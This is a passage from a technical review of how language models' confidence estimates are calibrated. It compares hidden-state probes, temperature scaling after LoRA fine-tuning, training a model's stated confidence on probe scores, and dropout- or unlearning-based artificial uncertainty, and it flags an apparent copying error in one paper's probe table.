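If training can spoil a model's output probabilities, it might also damage the hidden states that probes rely on. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* that some kinds of reasoning training do damage them. They compared models trained to write long chains of reasoning with non-reasoning versions of the same models. Some of the reasoning models were trained on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning (RL), and others with only one of the two.

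For each model, they trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of a TriviaQA question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They tested it on a random fifth of the questions and reported these probe accuracies:

| Training | Reasoning model | Non-reasoning version | Reasoning model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then RL | GLM-Z1-32B | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| Examples, then RL | Qwen3-32B | 61.1% | 65.1% |
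| RL only | DeepMath-Zero | 54.5% | 34.4% |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Examples only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2% | 47.2% |

The table, as published in May 2025, can't support Yao and colleagues' claim that training with only one stage removes information about uncertainty from the hidden states. They base this claim on the lower figures in the last three rows, but nine of the table's ten figures are identical to the share of TriviaQA questions that the same model answered correctly, which the paper reports elsewhere. Someone most likely copied the answer accuracies into the probe table by mistake. A probe that labelled every answer as right would also get roughly these scores, but its scores on a random fifth of the questions would rarely match the answer accuracies to a tenth of a point. The 15.5% for MiMo would be a strange result for any trained probe, because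 MiMo answered 15.5% of the questions correctly, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right about 84.5% of the time.

The paper's calibration results don't have this problem. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of samples that gave the most common answer. GLM-Z1-32B, which went through both stages, had an ECE of 0.120, compared with 0.146 for its non-reasoning version. The models trained with only one stage had higher ECE than their non-reasoning versions, at 0.156 against 0.114 for DeepMath-Zero and 0.183 against 0.110 for Qwen3-14B, which learned from examples only. These figures measure the models' outputs, so they don't show whether the hidden states lost any information.

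Reasoning training may also move the signal to a later token. A reasoning model does much of its reasoning after the question, and the hidden state at the end of the question can't reflect how that reasoning turns out. Some errors had little to do with what the model knew: among DeepMath-Zero's wrong TriviaQA answers, 14.7% came with reasoning that kept repeating the same flawed idea, and 4.3% didn't match the model's own reasoning. A probe on the question would struggle to predict either kind of error.

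In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B at a later position, the last token after the reasoning and before the answer. On TriviaQA, their linear probe had an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. On three other sets of factual questions, the probe, without further training, had an ECE between 0.014 and 0.078, compared with 0.436 to 0.661 for the stated confidence. So Qwen3-14B's hidden states still contained a well-calibrated signal, although its sampled answers had become less well calibrated in Yao's experiment. Sarfati and colleagues likewise found such a signal in a model trained with reinforcement learning to forecast.

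This makes it hard to believe that training on reasoning examples generally erases the signal, but it doesn't rule out a partial loss. To measure such a loss, researchers would have to probe the same model before and after reasoning training, at both positions. Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don’t Know*, take a similar view of fine-tuned models and propose to restore their honesty by training only a small number of parameters.

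How much training changes a model's weights is a poor guide to how much it harms calibration. The average change in GLM-Z1-32B was nearly 300 times that in DeepMath-Zero, yet GLM's calibration improved and DeepMath-Zero's got worse. The comparison is rough because the models come from different families, but it shows that even a small change to the weights can make calibration worse.

### Calibration after ordinary fine-tuning

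Developers more often fine-tune a model to do a task than to estimate uncertainty. In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to give good answers doesn't also make its probabilities good. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five text-classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. In these tasks, the probability the model gives to its chosen category is its P(correct).

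Cross-entropy here is measured relative to a system that ignores the text and always reports how common each category is, so a score above 1 is worse than ignoring the text. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored above 1 on four of the five tasks, including 2.24 on the bank messages. Fine-tuning greatly improved its choices and its probabilities on most tasks but left it overconfident. Stopping training early improved the probabilities but often made the choices slightly worse.

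Temperature scaling avoided this trade-off, because it doesn't change which category comes first. However, it worked only when they fitted the temperature on examples left out of the fine-tuning. Suppose a two-category model gives its choices a probability of 0.99, and is right 99% of the time on its training examples but 80% of the time on new ones. On the training examples its confidence is already accurate, so the best temperature is 1 and nothing changes. On new examples, the correct temperature is

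$$T=\frac{\ln(0.99/0.01)}{\ln(0.80/0.20)}\approx\frac{4.60}{1.39}\approx3.3$$

Holding back examples to fit the temperature leaves fewer for fine-tuning. To avoid this, Estienne and colleagues first fine-tune on 70% of the examples and fit the temperature on the other 30%. They then fine-tune the original model on all the examples and apply the same temperature. This assumes that the two fine-tuned models are about equally overconfident. The method gave the best or near-best results for both probabilities and choices.

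Before fine-tuning, temperature scaling alone worked poorly, and the models also needed a correction for favouring some categories. Fine-tuning apparently fixed that bias and left only overconfidence. These results apply when the prompts and type of text stay the same, and a temperature fitted on one task may not suit another.

### Using a probe to train stated confidence

If a probe is better calibrated than a model's stated confidence, a developer can train the model to state the probe's estimate. Other methods use an altered model, or hidden states from a later moment, to train a better probe. They differ in what training changes and in what has to run when someone asks a question:

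| Method | What training changes | What runs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Probe as a target for stated confidence | The generator's weights | The retrained generator |
| Future confidence distillation | Only the probes | The original generator and a probe |
| Artificial uncertainty | A temporary copy, or no weights if dropout creates the uncertainty | The original generator and a probe |

In *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, Cacioli (2026) used probe estimates as targets for LoRA fine-tuning. The adapters changed the key and output attention matrices and the three feed-forward matrices in each layer. The experiments covered eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In seven of them, a linear probe separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88. The models' stated confidence was almost always near the maximum, averaging about 95% to 99%.

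After fine-tuning, the stated confidence of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters was 91% to 115% as good as the probe at separating right from wrong answers. Average AUROC over repeated runs was 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B. On two datasets of new factual questions, AUROC was 0.757 and 0.834. The method still needed graded answers for a final correction with Platt scaling, which reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.042.

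The method worked less well at 70 billion parameters, where two-stage training closed 66% of the gap. That result came from the probabilities of the confidence tokens, not from the number the model wrote, so a user who sees only the text would not get the same benefit.

Cacioli interprets the original failure as a routing problem: the model has information about correctness, but little of it reaches the position where the model writes its confidence. Swapping hidden states at that position changed the stated confidence, while swapping them in the middle of the question had no effect beyond chance, which supports this interpretation. The swaps left 83% of answers unchanged, but this figure doesn't measure how many answers fine-tuning changed. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* similarly hypothesizes that models already have a weak ability to evaluate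 themselves and that training connects this ability to their confidence reports.

#### Rewriting the confidence in a model's own reasoning

Xi and colleagues tested the same idea on reasoning models. They had Qwen3-14B answer each TriviaQA training question 20 times, stating its reasoning and confidence each time, and used a probe to score every attempt. They then replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score. For example, the model named York as the first British European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85, when the right answer is Glasgow. The probe scored this answer 0.665, so they kept "York" in the training text but changed the confidence to 66.

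Another language model removed examples whose wording no longer fitted the new number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35. Xi and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the remaining examples. In this table, "new questions" are the averages over three other factual datasets:

| Source of stated confidence | Accuracy, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA | Accuracy, new questions | ECE, new questions | AUROC, new questions |
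|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.9% | 0.178 | 25.8% | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model, rescaled on TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.013 | 25.8% | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on the share of right attempts | 75.0% | 0.093 | 27.8% | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained on probe scores | 74.9% | 0.024 | 27.9% | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on each question's average probe score | 74.7% | 0.012 | 28.0% | 0.099 | 0.785 |

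On TriviaQA, rescaling worked at least as well as most of the training methods, but it did much worse on new questions. This is good evidence for changing where the confidence comes from and not just its scale.

The share of correct attempts estimated the model's success rate on the training questions more accurately than the probe's score did, but it was a worse training target. Xi and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can learn to predict a score computed from its own hidden states, whereas the share of correct attempts also depends on things those states don't represent, which the model can only memorise question by question. When they kept the probe's ranking of the training examples but took the values from the share of correct attempts, ECE on new questions was 0.145, so most of the benefit of using the probe's score came from its ranking.

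Training on the same texts with the original confidence left in place raised accuracy just as much, so the gain did not come from the probe. It probably came from starting with the base model. The base model had not been through the original model's later training, and 10,000 trivia examples can't replace all of it, so a developer would have to test mathematics, coding and safety again. When training started from the finished reasoning model instead, accuracy stayed at 72.9% on TriviaQA and 25.8% on new questions, where the ECE was 0.135.

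The model's written confidence was also less well calibrated than the probe whose scores it was trained on. On the three new datasets, the original model's probe had an average ECE of about 0.056, half that of the written confidence. A developer who can run the probe directly may have little reason to train the model to imitate it.

Probe scores aren't clearly the best training target either. ConfTuner, which trains the final confidence on graded answers with a Brier-type loss, had an AUROC of 0.815 on new questions, higher than any method in the table, and an ECE of 0.125. But among its responses that also stated a confidence during the reasoning, that confidence differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28.0% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on probe scores.

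#### What the model inherits from its target

A model trained on a probe's scores also inherits the probe's errors. In a multiple-choice experiment, Qwen sometimes gave the same wrong answer no matter how the options were ordered. The probe's score for these answers was high, at 0.67, and the retrained model's confidence in them stayed high too.

Whatever the target, the training examples need to include enough wrong answers. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the target was the agreement among a model's sampled answers. The planned experiment on Gemma 3 4B failed because it left out questions whose most common answer was wrong, so the confidence targets varied too little. The method worked in a second attempt that used all 2,000 questions, including 893 whose most common answer was wrong. The researchers made this change after seeing the failure, so the result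 needs replication.

A probe used as a training target needs to be validated again after training, on the retrained model's graded answers, because training changes both the hidden states the probe reads and the answers it scores. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) avoids part of this problem by changing only layers after the one its probe reads. *HARISSA* instead fits and calibrates its probes after fine-tuning, on the adapted model's answers. Validation is harder when the probe's estimate is used as feedback throughout training, as in *When Words Fall Short* (2026), because the model keeps changing.

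### Predicting later confidence before the answer

Kale uses a probe that reads the hidden state after an answer to train one that reads it before. The later probe, trained on graded answers, first gives each training answer a score $t_i$. A second linear predictor then learns to produce the same score from the state before the answer, $h_i^{\text{pre}}$, by minimising

$$\sum_i\bigl(v^{\top}h_i^{\text{pre}}+c-t_i\bigr)^2$$

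plus a penalty on large weights. Only $v$ and $c$ change in this step, and the language model stays frozen. The second predictor has no more information than an ordinary early probe. It can do better because $t_i$ distinguishes between a lucky guess and a secure answer, while a grade gives both the value 1.

Kale tested this on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The AUROCs were:

| Questions | Early probe trained on grades | Early probe trained on later scores | Later probe |
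|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

On factual questions, ECE was 0.161 for the ordinary early probe, 0.133 for the one trained on later scores and 0.104 for the later probe. Training on later scores helped least in mathematics, perhaps because it is hard to predict how a calculation will go before the model does it.

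The new probe transferred to other datasets of the same kind, but much less well between different kinds, such as factual questions and mathematics. Kale also reports an advantage with as few as 25 training examples, but the scores for those examples came from the later probe, which had learned from the full set of about a thousand grades. The method therefore reduces computation in use but doesn't reduce the grading needed. It makes most sense for a system that may decline a question, since one that always answers can use the more accurate later probe.

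### Artificial uncertainty

Hager and colleagues used dropout, as described earlier, to create artificial uncertainty when a model makes too few mistakes to train a probe. They also tried unlearning, which trains a copy of the model to do badly on easy questions. Ordinary training moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss $\ell$, and unlearning moves them the opposite way:

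$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\lambda\nabla\ell(\theta_t)$$

As with dropout, they then applied the probe to the original model. The damage has to be mild, or the copy's hidden states will differ too much from the original's for the probe to transfer. Without hard questions to tune on, they chose the amount of damage that made the probe's estimates on easy questions vary the most.

The comparison covered 12 cases, combining two hard tests, three models, and probes that read the hidden states either before or after the answer. Dropout gave a better Brier score than an ordinary probe in 11 cases, and unlearning did in 10. The gain came almost entirely from calibration. Dropout lowered AUROC in half of the cases, and unlearning raised it in only four.

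These probes may work mainly by giving lower estimates, which helps when an ordinary probe is badly overconfident. The ordinary probe was best calibrated for Phi-4 on MMLU-Pro before the answer, and there both methods increased ECE, from 0.106 to 0.141 with dropout and to 0.120 with unlearning.

Dropout worsened the Brier score in five of six cases on a set of easy school science questions. For Phi-4, which got 98% of them right, ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.181 when the probe read the state after the answer. Unlearning was equal or better in five of the six, though two of the published rows for Phi-4 are identical, which may be a copying error. It takes considerably more computation, but it is probably the safer choice if most questions in use will be easy. A developer who can collect even a small set of hard, graded questions should first check whether rescaling an ordinary probe does as well.
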